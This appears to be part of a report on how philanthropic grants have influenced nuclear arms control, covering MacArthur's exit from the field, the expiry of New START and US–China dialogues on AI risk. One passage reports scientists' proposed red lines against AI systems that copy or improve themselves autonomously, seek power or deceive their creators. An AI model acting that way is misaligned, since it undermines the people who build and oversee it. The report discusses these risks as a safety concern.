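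The evaluators described three kinds of change, using terms from Liz Ruedy of Democracy Fund, another American foundation. Palliative change slows a decline, stabilising change keeps things as they are, and transformative change improves them. Most of the change they found was palliative. After Trump left the Iran deal (the JCPOA), for example, MacArthur funded groups that were helping European governments to keep it going. One grantee said that "a slow death of the JCPOA is better than a quick death".

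These terms help a funder see the value of defensive work, which produces no treaty. They can also hide failure, because a grantee can claim that almost any collapse would have come sooner without the grant. The evaluators did not try to estimate the length of any delay.

### Four gains in three countries

Gienapp and colleagues gave four main examples of grantees who had helped change policy on weapons material. The most expensive concerned a half-built plant in South Carolina, where the US government planned to turn 17 tons of surplus plutonium into mixed-oxide fuel for power stations. The process would have made the material easier to steal. Grantees argued against the plan for years and worked out other ways to dispose of the plutonium.

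The government closed the project in 2018. Officials confirmed that the grantees had influenced the debate. But by 2014 the expected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which would have turned many people against the plant anyway. The government now wants to use the site to make plutonium cores for new bombs.

MacArthur's grantees also wanted the US Navy to run its submarines on low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb. In 2016 Congress began funding research on such a fuel, at $5 million a year at first and $10 million in 2019. Congressional staff confirmed that the grantees had influenced this decision. But the Navy resisted the idea, and funding research is only an early step towards changing the fuel.

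The evidence that a grantee influenced policy is best for Japan, which holds a large stock of plutonium from spent reactor fuel. A 1988 agreement with the United States let either government ask to renegotiate their nuclear trade after thirty years. In 2015 one grantee, anticipating that date, began urging officials in both countries to reduce the stock. In July 2018 the Japanese government publicly accepted for the first time that it needed to reduce the stock, and its atomic energy commission later adopted some of the grantee's specific recommendations. Former American officials confirmed that the grantee had influenced the decision.

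In Finland, a grantee worked with the nuclear regulator on a tamper-proof digital record of spent fuel buried deep underground. The regulator was still testing it in 2020.

These gains hardly affected world stocks of fissile material. Between 2015 and 2019 the estimated stock of highly enriched uranium fell from 1,370 to 1,315 tonnes, and that of plutonium rose from 505 to 520 tonnes. Both differences are within the margin of error, and the evaluators found no link between the grants and either change.

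### Congress and the unofficial talks

MacArthur also paid for 18 fellows to work on nuclear issues in congressional offices of both parties. In the Congress that began in January 2019, senators who had hosted a fellow had introduced 13 of the Senate's 15 nuclear bills by the time of the evaluation. Senators who already cared about nuclear weapons were more likely to want a fellow, so this figure may overstate the fellows' influence. The evaluators found no sign that the two parties had moved closer on nuclear issues. Members of Congress devoted less than one percent of their public statements to the subject.

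Grantees also organised unofficial talks with Russians, North Koreans and Iranians. A representative of US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, asked for one of the meetings with the Russians, and American officials sometimes supplied questions for participants to ask. Diplomats valued the chance to speak frankly, but the evaluators could not link these talks to any improvement in official dialogue. By 2020 the United States had left the INF Treaty and the Iran deal, and was leaving an agreement that let countries fly over each other's territory to observe military forces.

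Gienapp and colleagues concluded that there was no "clear line of sight" from the grants to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030. In *Nuclear Challenges*, a more flattering account on the MacArthur Foundation's website, staff write that the evaluators found grantees had "a significant impact towards reducing the risk posed by nuclear weapons". But the evaluators wrote that they could identify no link between the grants and the number of nuclear weapons or of countries that have them.

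### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur decided to end the programme after a review in late 2020. In Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*, Valerie Chang, who managed the programme, said the reason was that it lacked a clear path to its goal. She added that every Big Bet had a time limit and a midpoint review.

Politics had turned against the programme. MacArthur chose its goal at the end of the Obama years, when a series of summits was persuading countries to give up their stocks of bomb material, and Trump won the presidency about a year later. The evaluators found that grantees could make good use of a policy window but could rarely open one or keep one open. Grantees could reach middle-ranking officials, but Trump and his closest advisers made the main decisions.

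The plan also had flaws that a better political climate would not have fixed. Nobody had worked out how informing officials and keeping channels of communication open would lead to a worldwide agreement. Since the 1990s, diplomats had discussed a treaty to ban new production of bomb material without starting negotiations, and MacArthur's grantees had no way to persuade the reluctant governments. The foundation spread its money over many subjects, and grantees seldom coordinated with one another. Several told the evaluators that when they received their grants, they knew little about the strategy they were meant to carry out.

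MacArthur also stopped sooner than its plan suggested. The plan's date of 2025 for a stable regime was based on voters electing a more sympathetic president in 2020, who would then need a full term. They elected Joe Biden, who extended New START two weeks after taking office, but MacArthur had already decided to leave. Its leadership had changed too. John Palfrey had become president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who directed the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run Ploughshares.

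Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, called the decision "puzzling" in the association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. He asked why the board, if it thought it could not meet this goal, did not set a more realistic one. Gienapp and colleagues had recommended revising the plan rather than leaving, and had listed openings for further work, such as rules for new kinds of reactor. They had studied one strategy, not the value of nuclear grants in general.

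MacArthur was right that its goal was out of reach, since no government is negotiating an agreement to eliminate weapons material. But the evidence it cited is as good a reason to shrink the programme as to end it. A foundation may reasonably decide that its money would do more good elsewhere, but MacArthur has not publicly made that case. Kimball's complaint is therefore fair, although his organisation, the Arms Control Association, relied on MacArthur for a quarter of its budget.

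### Thirty million dollars to say goodbye

MacArthur left more carefully than Hewlett had. It told grantees well in advance and set aside about $30 million for three final years of "capstone" grants. ORS Impact also evaluated these grants, using 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) rates the four main aims as having made no, some, mixed or good progress.

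| Aim of the closing grants | Amount | Organisations | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep key organisations going | $12.8 million | 10 | Good progress |
| Bring new people into the field | $5.5 million | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 | Some progress |
| Reduce the risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 | Some progress |

The highest rating is generous. MacArthur had defined the aim as offering flexible support, which it could achieve by making the grants. It also wanted the ten organisations to replace its money, but fewer than half had found any replacement, and most of the ten worried that they could not continue as before.

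The same shortage affected the grants to bring in new people. Some grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of poor working conditions and a lack of funding. MacArthur had paid to recruit them while reducing the money that might have employed them later. Its staff concluded that a funder should plan its exit at the start and be clear about it.

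### Depending on one donor

Toma mapped who funded whom between 2014 and 2020 and called MacArthur a "keystone". The foundation supported the big institutions and also a group of smaller ones that had few other major donors. It provided $400,000 of the Arms Control Association's $1.6 million budget. John Tierney, a former congressman who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told its supporters that the centre was one of the foundation's larger beneficiaries.

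MacArthur provided about a third of private nuclear funding according to Toma's figures, or about 45 percent according to its own estimate. Either way, its decision affected nearly every organisation in a small field at once.

Other funders had left before MacArthur. Ford lost interest after the Cold War, and the W. Alton Jones Foundation, which had helped to pay for the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, broke up in the early 2000s. Each departure made the remaining organisations more dependent on the donors that stayed.

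This dependence affected how grantees behaved even before MacArthur left. Some told Gienapp and colleagues that organisations were reluctant to work together because they competed for the same few funders. Toma adds that a donor can keep a weak organisation alive for years on grants too small for it to do anything well. On that view, MacArthur's exit gave some groups a reason to merge or close. But Toma also expected a "brain drain", because experts who leave for other work may not come back.

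### Who stayed and who came in

Carnegie stayed in the field and again became the largest private nuclear funder. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) puts its total since 1983 at about $180 million. MacArthur spent more than half that amount on its Big Bet in under six years.

The main newcomer was Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors on where to give. It hired Carl Robichaud, who had run Carnegie's nuclear grants, and planned to give about $10 million a year. Allowing for Longview's planned giving, Toma expected private funding to fall by about $5 million a year after 2023, less than MacArthur's departure seemed to imply.

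In April 2025 Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and PAX sapiens started a joint fund. Founders Pledge is a charity whose members promise to give away part of what they earn from selling their companies. The fund had $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*. That is about a third of what MacArthur gave in an average two-year period, though each donor also makes its own grants. The Sweden-based Global Challenges Foundation joined later.

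The joint fund had expected to make grants of at least $500,000. The first eight, announced in January 2026, ranged from $300,000 to $450,000 and came to about $3 million. They include funding for war games on the use of a few nuclear weapons and for research at MIT on whether anyone could detect a warhead in orbit. Carnegie announced 12 grants of its own the same day. The 20 grants total $8.2 million, just over half of what MacArthur used to give in an average year.

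A shared fund protects grantees a little better than a single large donor, since one member can leave without ending the programme. But its members decide together, so an organisation that fails to persuade them has fewer other funders to approach.

### The end of New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. It came into force on 5 February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to stay within the limits.

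New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted what he called "a new, improved and modernized" agreement that would include China, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, so Chinese leaders see little reason to accept limits.

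Two days after the treaty lapsed, Lewis and Stein discussed reports of a handshake agreement that neither country would do anything drastic for six months while the two governments talked (*(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). The six months ended in August. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

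Each government blames the other. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, said in July that the United States had ignored Moscow's proposals. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a report for a Russian state broadcaster, quotes him as saying that Washington was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles and to refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons, though he conceded that Washington was not yet talking openly of a larger arsenal. Moscow's case is weaker than it sounds, because Russia had stopped taking part in the treaty's checks three years earlier, and a promise to keep the limits would have been hard to verify without inspections.

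In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen in November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date for it and did not mention a treaty to reduce weapons. Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

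Private money still funds some unofficial contact between Americans and Russians. A week before New START expired, Carnegie announced grants that included $350,000 to the National Academy of Sciences for Track II talks with Russia.

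## Which kinds of grants plausibly changed outcomes

Since the 1950s, private donors have tried to influence nuclear arms control with five main kinds of grant. They have funded technical demonstrations, supported experts for years at a time, organised unofficial dialogues, paid directly for work that governments wanted done, and backed campaigns to win votes.

The table starts with the cases with the strongest evidence that private money made a difference. Costs are in dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and exclude contributions from governments, universities and volunteers.

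| Case | Kind of grant | Rough cost | How it reached a decision | Evidence that the money made a difference | How long the result lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium from Vinča, 2002 | Direct payment | $5 million | Covered a clean-up that US law did not allow officials to fund | Strong | Permanent |
| Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986 | Technical demonstration | $2.4 million in the first year | Proved that Moscow would accept foreign instruments | Fairly strong, for bringing official stations forward by a few years | Official stations followed from 1988 |
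| Nunn–Lugar Act, 1991 | Long-term support for experts | $5 million from MacArthur, plus Carnegie's grants | Experts briefed senators who wanted to act | Moderate, for a faster law | Over 20 years in Russia; continues elsewhere |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Dialogue | Tens of thousands a year for the American branch | Soviet scientists took up the American argument | Moderate to weak | 30 years |
| MacArthur's Nuclear Challenges, 2015–2020 | Mixed | $100.8 million | Grantees advised middle-ranking officials | Moderate for a few small changes, none for the main goal | Mixed |
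| Nuclear Cities Initiative, late 1990s | Long-term support for experts | $768,000 | The Energy Department adopted a grantee's plan | Moderate for adoption, weak for results | Ended in 2003 |
| Talks with Iran from 2002 | Dialogue | $4.3 million for the Iran Project | Former diplomats briefed officials | Weak | Under three years before the US left the deal |
| University centres from 1973 | Long-term support for experts | $4.5 million from Ford, then parts of much larger programmes | Former fellows entered government | Weak for most single decisions | Harvard's centre still runs |
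| Fuel bank, 2006 | Direct payment | $50 million | Governments had to match the gift | Weak | Open since 2019, apparently unused |
| New START vote, 2010 | Campaign | Part of Hewlett's $24.7 million | Supported wavering Republicans | Weak | 15 years |
| Iran deal vote, 2015 | Campaign | $4 million to $12 million | Supported Democrats under pressure | Weak | Under three years |
| Test ban, 1963 | Dialogue | Small | Soviet diplomats proposed the scientists' sealed stations | Very weak, since the treaty left the stations out | Still in force |
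| Black Sea experiment, 1989 | Technical demonstration | Unknown | An American scientist wrote to General Powell, who said no | Very weak | No direct result |

### A tentative ranking

Long-term support for experts has the strongest claim to have changed outcomes, mainly because of the Nunn–Lugar Act. Even if the grants brought the law forward by only a few months, the Soviet state was falling apart during those months. Support for experts also helped other kinds of grants succeed. For example, Thomas Cochran thought of the seismic stations while working on reference books that Ford had funded. The main objection is that Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur together spent close to $190 million on their programmes between 1973 and the early 1990s, and only one law clearly owes much to them.

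Direct payments come second. At Vinča, NTI paid about $2 million for each bomb's worth of uranium, and nobody doubts that the uranium was removed. Such opportunities are rare because a government has to want the job done but be unable to pay for part of it. NTI's fuel bank cost ten times as much as the Vinča project and has had no visible effect on any country's plans.

Grants for technical demonstrations come third. The seismic stations in Kazakhstan changed what officials believed Moscow would allow, and seismologists kept using the network that followed. The Black Sea experiment was just as daring but had no traceable effect on policy.

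Dialogues rank fourth, but this is the least certain ranking, and a single document from a Moscow archive could move them to first. If the scientists persuaded Soviet leaders to limit missile defences, dialogues had the best return of any kind of grant, because a very small sum helped to produce a treaty that lasted thirty years. But the leaders may have already given up on missile defence, in which case no treaty clearly depended on a dialogue.

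Campaign grants are the least likely to have changed outcomes. In both Senate votes, the president and the Democratic leaders were already pushing for the result the campaigners wanted. The nuclear freeze movement may have influenced Reagan more than either campaign influenced the Senate, but large donors joined it late, so it is poor evidence of what grants can achieve.

Each kind of grant has only a few cases, and each of the top three is ranked on the basis of a single success. Ranking campaigns below Vinča and the Nunn–Lugar research is fairly safe, but one new case could change the rest of the order.

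### What the stronger cases had in common

In the stronger cases, someone had a specific proposal ready. Carter's team had finished its study a few weeks before the senators needed it, and NTI could offer to pay for a particular clean-up. The people with the proposal could also reach someone in power, usually because earlier grants or meetings had introduced them. And in each case politics had shifted for reasons unrelated to the funder, such as Gorbachev's rise or the failed coup of 1991.

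These features do not guarantee success. The plan for Russia's closed nuclear cities was specific and well connected in Washington, but it failed. By 2013 the Iran Project had a proposal, access, a decade of support and a political opening, yet the United States left the nuclear deal less than three years after it was reached. The shared features help explain how an idea becomes policy, but are much less useful for explaining whether the policy lasts.

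The grantees also differed in how much persuading they had to do. American scientists argued about missile defence with their Soviet colleagues for years, while Carter's briefings helped turn the Senate in less than a week, and NTI did not need to persuade anyone that the uranium at Vinča was dangerous. NTI was only a year old at the time, although Nunn had worked on the problem for decades. The seismologists had a willing government in Moscow but an unwilling one in Washington, an obstacle the other successful projects did not face.

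A dialogue probably achieves most when rivals have few other ways to talk. According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a 2022 case study, American and Soviet scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy when they first met at Pugwash in 1957. Soviet scientists could read American arguments in journals, but their authors had American interests in mind. In person, the Americans could explain why limits on anti-ballistic missiles would also benefit the Soviet Union, and they could try again the next year.

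### How a few experts can influence a state

In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler explains the ABM Treaty with an analogy to evolution. Experts produce competing ideas, a government selects one, and that idea then spreads to other countries. He argues that the important selection happened in Washington, where officials based negotiations with Moscow on the American theory of stability. On this account, a foundation can add to the ideas that officials choose from.

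Adler also found that the arms control experts belonged to several factions that disagreed with each other but shared rivals, such as strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won. A funder therefore does not need a field in which everyone agrees. But Adler's account does not rule out the simpler explanation that governments choose whichever ideas already suit them.

In *The paradox of state strength* (1995), Evangelista argues that scientists had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. The Soviet system gave outsiders few ways in, but a scientist who convinced the leader did not then have to convince a parliament or the press. Gorbachev, for example, could overrule a weapons laboratory to let American physicists measure a warhead. Even small matters went to the top of the Communist Party. In January 1960 Rotblat wrote to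 a Soviet scientist to propose a Pugwash meeting that might help the official test ban talks, and seven weeks later the Secretariat of the Party's Central Committee took up the question of Soviet participation.

After 1989 Soviet scientists could campaign much more freely, but Evangelista found that they achieved less. American campaigners had long been free to campaign and had also struggled to change policy. In 1986, for example, the House voted for a nuclear test moratorium that never became law. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of American and Russian expert networks, similarly describes 1990s programmes that showed promise and then faltered.

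A funder whose influence depends on one leader can also lose it without warning. The Iranian participants in the Rockefeller Brothers Fund's talks lost most of their access when a new president took office in 2005.

The work of the political scientist John Kingdon, which Evangelista cites, explains the timing. *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) describes three largely separate processes that shape which issues the US government takes up. Officials notice problems, specialists work out proposals, and elections and public opinion change what politicians will accept. A policy window opens when a problem suddenly looks urgent or politics shift, and someone with a proposal ready can then connect all three. In 1991 the coup made the problem urgent, Carter's study helped to supply the proposal, and Lugar's support made it easier for Republicans to vote yes.

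Onderco (2025), in *Civil Society and Nuclear Risk Reduction*, reports a similar view from Patricia Lewis of the British think tank Chatham House. She thought one of her papers had helped governments start discussing nuclear weapons as a humanitarian problem, but doubted it would have had the same effect ten years earlier.

Policy windows are much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict. Carnegie paid for years of work on the Soviet Union without expecting it to collapse. Kingdon's theory therefore supports paying for proposals and people before anyone needs them, and accepting that many will never be used. It is less useful to a foundation that must show results by a fixed date, as MacArthur tried to do with its 2030 target.

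### The argument that states sign only what suits them

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control has never worked and cannot work. He reasoned that the more two countries want to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons, while countries willing to sign a treaty have little reason to fight and so hardly need it. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes his summary that arms control "works best when least needed". If Gray is right, foundations mostly funded work on agreements that governments would have made anyway.

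Other sceptics think that arms control can do harm. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that Gray founded, argues that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it hesitates to punish cheating. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), the institute's vice-president and a former Pentagon official, calls it naive to expect agreements to reduce the risk of war. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that governments often negotiate to gain an advantage, so even the existence of talks is weak evidence of cooperation. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) attribute the end of the Cold War mainly to Soviet economic decline rather than to new ideas.

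Much of the nuclear record fits Gray's view. Reagan and Gorbachev signed their treaty as relations improved, and New START expired while Russia was at war in Ukraine. The 1963 test ban fits less well, because it came only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, though neither country gave up much by signing it.

Gray's argument is weaker when the danger does not come from hostility. In 1991 the main fear was that a collapsing state would lose control of its weapons, and both governments wanted to prevent that, so cooperation was both possible and urgently needed. The uranium at Vinča was a similar problem, since nobody in either government gained from leaving it badly guarded.

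A country's interests also depend on what its leaders believe. Soviet leaders reversed their view of missile defences between 1967 and 1969, while their country was still a rival of the United States. They may have learned that the technology was poor, or they may have accepted the scientists' argument, and only the first explanation supports Gray's theory. The theory also risks becoming circular, because any treaty that two countries sign can count as proof that they did not need it.

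The two most convincing results for arms reduction, Nunn–Lugar and Vinča, came from work on dangers that rival governments shared. Gray's view is a good reason for funders to look for such dangers and to expect less from grants meant to make hostile governments accept limits.

### Whether hardly any success began without grants

Michael Krepon, a think tank founder, claimed nearly the opposite in *The Gift of Giving* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He wrote that it is hard to think of a big success in arms control that people working on grants had not conceived and promoted first. He argued that officials are too busy to act as their own think tanks, so they borrow ideas from outside. He began the article by warning readers of his conflicts of interest.

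The claim could be true even if the grants achieved very little. MacArthur alone funded hundreds of recipients, and among that many people writing proposals, somebody will have suggested almost anything a government later does. By Krepon's standard, President Bush's removal of nuclear weapons from surface ships in 1991 would count as a success that grantees began, because Cochran had proposed it in a letter two years earlier. That letter had no known influence on the decision.

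The U.S. government also paid for some of the early thinking. Jerome Wiesner, whom Adler quotes, was directing the staff of the Gaither study, which President Eisenhower had commissioned, when he became convinced that nobody could protect the American people in a nuclear war. Albert Wohlstetter did his influential work on the vulnerability of bombers at RAND, which depended on Air Force money.

When MacArthur left the field, Krepon argued in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet* that every year without a nuclear war counts as a success for the foundations that worked to prevent one. He is right that prevention leaves little trace, and that a donor who looks only for new treaties will undervalue it. But nuclear weapons also went unused in years when foundations spent almost nothing, and no outcome short of a war could count against his view. His claim is most believable for the theory of stability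 and the plan for securing Soviet weapons, where the experts' work came before the policy and officials are known to have used it.

### What the record leaves out

People write about successes far more often than about failures. If forty dialogues had no effect, but the governments involved happened to reach agreements after four of them, historians would find four apparent successes, and few people would study the other thirty-six. Secrecy can also cause the opposite error by hiding real successes.

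Nobody seems to have drawn up a full list of the dialogues between rival states, although the doctoral student who commented on the 2022 case study suggested doing so. Even a full list would not show whether these unofficial talks led to agreements. Better relations make both easier, so the two can occur together when neither caused the other, a problem noted in the study.

Evangelista designed his research on Soviet policy to address part of this difficulty. He compared issues on which scientists were active with issues on which they were not, and included decisions that went against them. His evidence is therefore better than a single success story, though it covers only one country.

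Many historians of Pugwash also took part in it. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Clavarino points out that Rotblat wrote many of the works on Pugwash and that a former Pugwash secretary general wrote most of the Italian ones. Evangelista describes Millionshchikov's 1972 report as an attempt to justify further government support. Spencer's *The impact of Pugwash* records that Rotblat told an interviewer the conferences' effects sometimes appeared only much later. That may be true, but it also means that supporters can always say a conference with no result may still have one.

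Scholars have also had ties to the people they study. Adler's research was partly funded by the Harvard centre that Ford had founded, and he thanked Schelling and Nye for their comments. Evangelista completed his 1995 article at the same centre.

Funders sponsor much of the research on their own influence, but the findings are not always favorable. MacArthur helped Krepon write a history of arms control that gives philanthropy a central part, and Carnegie paid for Onderco's study. Onderco concluded that civil society has "not really" directly reduced the risk of nuclear use this century, although it has brought new people and ideas into the debate. The evaluators MacArthur hired were just as blunt about the foundation's main goal.

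The choice of which grants to write about probably distorts the record more than the sponsors' wishes do. Joel Fleishman included the Nunn–Lugar Act in a casebook on foundations, but warned, as Soskis notes, that a straight line from the grants to the law "would be a gross oversimplification". Even with that caution, the case involves grants that were followed by a law, and grants that led nowhere offer no such outcome to write about.

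Even the amount spent is uncertain. Carnegie Corporation of New York has put its nuclear spending at about $250 million over four decades and, more recently, at about $180 million since 1983. The larger figure covers work in several programmes, which may explain the difference.

These biases affect some kinds of grants more than others. Dialogues are private, cheap and numerous, so the record probably misses many that failed. Campaigners have a reason to claim credit for votes, because they want to impress donors. The results of a direct payment are much easier to check, because inspectors can weigh the uranium.

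## Dialogues between AI scientists and between rival states

Donors who want to repeat the Cold War dialogues now have another pair of rivals to bring together, the United States and China, which lead in artificial intelligence. Their governments held no formal talks on its risks from May 2024 to May 2026. Private donors have paid for American and Chinese experts to discuss those risks since 2019, and eminent AI scientists from China and the West have held their own meetings since 2023.

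### The Brookings–Tsinghua talks

In July 2019, Brookings Institution staff asked Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, whether her research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing would hold talks on AI and national security. The first meeting took place that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks, described the motives in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), a public discussion among participants. An AI program had beaten the best human players at Go, and people in both capitals were talking about an arms race. Meserole feared that each country would build AI weapons because it had misread the other.

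The group met in neutral countries and published nothing for the first few years. Before the early meetings, each side wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. If American officers believe that China does not understand the weaknesses of AI weapons and will deploy them anyway, they have a reason to skip their own safety checks to keep up. Chinese officers may reason the same way. Meserole thinks the memos weakened that argument for skipping checks. That may be true of the participants, but they did not run the weapons programmes.

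Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, designed scenarios and war games for the group. In a typical scenario, an AI-enabled weapon does something nobody intended, and the players are not told whether it is American or Chinese. Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same team, looking for ways to stop the accident from leading to war.

The group also wrote a glossary that compares each government's published definitions of terms such as "autonomous weapons systems", so that diplomats can see where the definitions differ. The two teams do not try to agree on a single definition. The first part came out in August 2024, nearly five years after the talks began. The five main nuclear powers had taken ten years to produce a similar glossary of nuclear terms.

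The group had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Colin Kahl, who had been under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration, was leading the American team by 2025. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official talks of May 2024, names two donors, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. It does not say how much they gave or name any officials the group briefed.

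Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, is an Australian mining magnate whose company sells most of its iron ore to China, so critics could say that he has a commercial interest in good relations. Pugwash's organisers had a similar problem with their donor Cyrus Eaton. Brookings is better protected from this criticism because it is an established institution with many other donors.

### Scientists' meetings and other channels

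The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closer to Pugwash. The non-profit Safe AI Forum convenes them. Participants have included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025, each of which produced a public statement.

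In Beijing the scientists proposed "red lines" against building AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice they added that developers of frontier AI, the most capable general models at a given time, should have to demonstrate to their own governments that a system will not cross these lines. They also wanted an international body to coordinate the work, and suggested that countries could close their markets to developers who ignored global standards. The Venice statement appears in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* in Noema, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. The scientists were asking for much more than the sealed seismic stations of 1962, because their plan would need new laws in every country with a leading developer.

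Other channels cover AI along with other subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, and the China-U.S. Green Fund held their eighth dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and people from industry discussed computer chips, AI and mobile networks, and drew up recommendations for both governments. In August 2026 Chinese government departments took part in a Track 1.5 dialogue in Beijing with Americans from organisations including the Asia Society, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing focuses on political trust* (2026). The agenda included AI, trade and political relations. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment also convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts.

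### The official talks

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and their officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in Obama's White House and is now at Brookings, calls that meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) and says the two governments had not agreed on an agenda beforehand. In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and declared that humans, not AI, must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

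The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again until Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 and agreed with Xi to restart the dialogue. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They could not agree on a name for the talks. The White House fact sheet, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the Chinese text, refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", because Trump dislikes the word AI, while the Chinese text calls it an AI dialogue.

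Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations on 10 November that the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's account that they agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports a more general call from Xi to keep AI under human control. Neither account defines a major operation or specifies how much a human must do.

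### Whether the unofficial talks shaped the official ones

The best candidate for a policy influenced by these dialogues is the November 2024 statement in which the American and Chinese presidents endorsed human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings had reported that spring that its American and Chinese experts agreed on this principle. Kahl later said the group was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed it. Forrest went further and attributed the presidents' progress to the glossary.

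Forrest's version cannot be right, because the glossary came out only three months before the presidents met and the US government had already adopted the principle in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The timing is consistent with Kahl's more careful claim, at least on the Chinese side. In May 2024 an American official was still publicly asking China and Russia to make the same promise, so the Chinese experts had accepted the principle before their government did publicly. Soviet scientists were similarly ahead of their leaders on missile defence in the 1960s.

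The evidence that the idea then moved from the experts to Xi is weaker than in the missile defence case, where historians have at least traced the scientists' ties to the leadership. American officials were also pressing China directly. *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a May 2026 issue of a newsletter on Chinese AI safety, attributes the nuclear statement to the official Geneva talks. Xi also gave up little by making the promise, because Chinese leaders have always kept tight personal control over their nuclear weapons. The two governments would probably have reached the agreement without Brookings and Tsinghua, though the experts may have helped Chinese officials see that it was not a trap.

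The incident channel of September 2026 also resembles an idea participants had proposed. In May Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, had called for a way to communicate about AI incidents. But officials could easily have got the idea without a private meeting, since Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963.

Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua participant, proposed extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons some months before the presidents agreed on human involvement in major military operations. The timing is again consistent with influence, but there is no public evidence from either government that an unofficial meeting led to any of these steps. Such evidence took decades to emerge for Pugwash, and most of the AI dialogues are only a few years old.

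### Continuity, access and a proposal

The Cold War dialogues that came closest to changing policy had three advantages. The same people kept meeting, some of them could reach their leaders, and they had a specific idea to pass on.

| Dialogue | Continuity | Access to leaders | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua | 14 rounds since 2019 | Former senior officials on both sides, but the Americans mostly served Democrats | Human control of nuclear weapons, which both governments adopted |
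| IDAIS | At least four meetings since 2023 | Famous scientists, most of them outside government | Red lines and an international body, which would need new laws |
| Digital economy talks | Eight rounds by October 2025 | Former officials | Recommendations on several subjects |
| Track 1.5 dialogue | Three meetings since 2023 | Chinese government departments take part | AI is one subject among several |

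Continuity is the AI dialogues' main strength. The Brookings–Tsinghua group kept going through the pandemic and two changes of president, and held three more rounds between January 2025 and June 2026, when official talks were mostly frozen. Hass says some meetings seem to achieve nothing and are then followed by sudden progress. This is a good argument for patient funding, but his claim is hard to disprove, like Rotblat's belief that the effects of Pugwash might appear years later.

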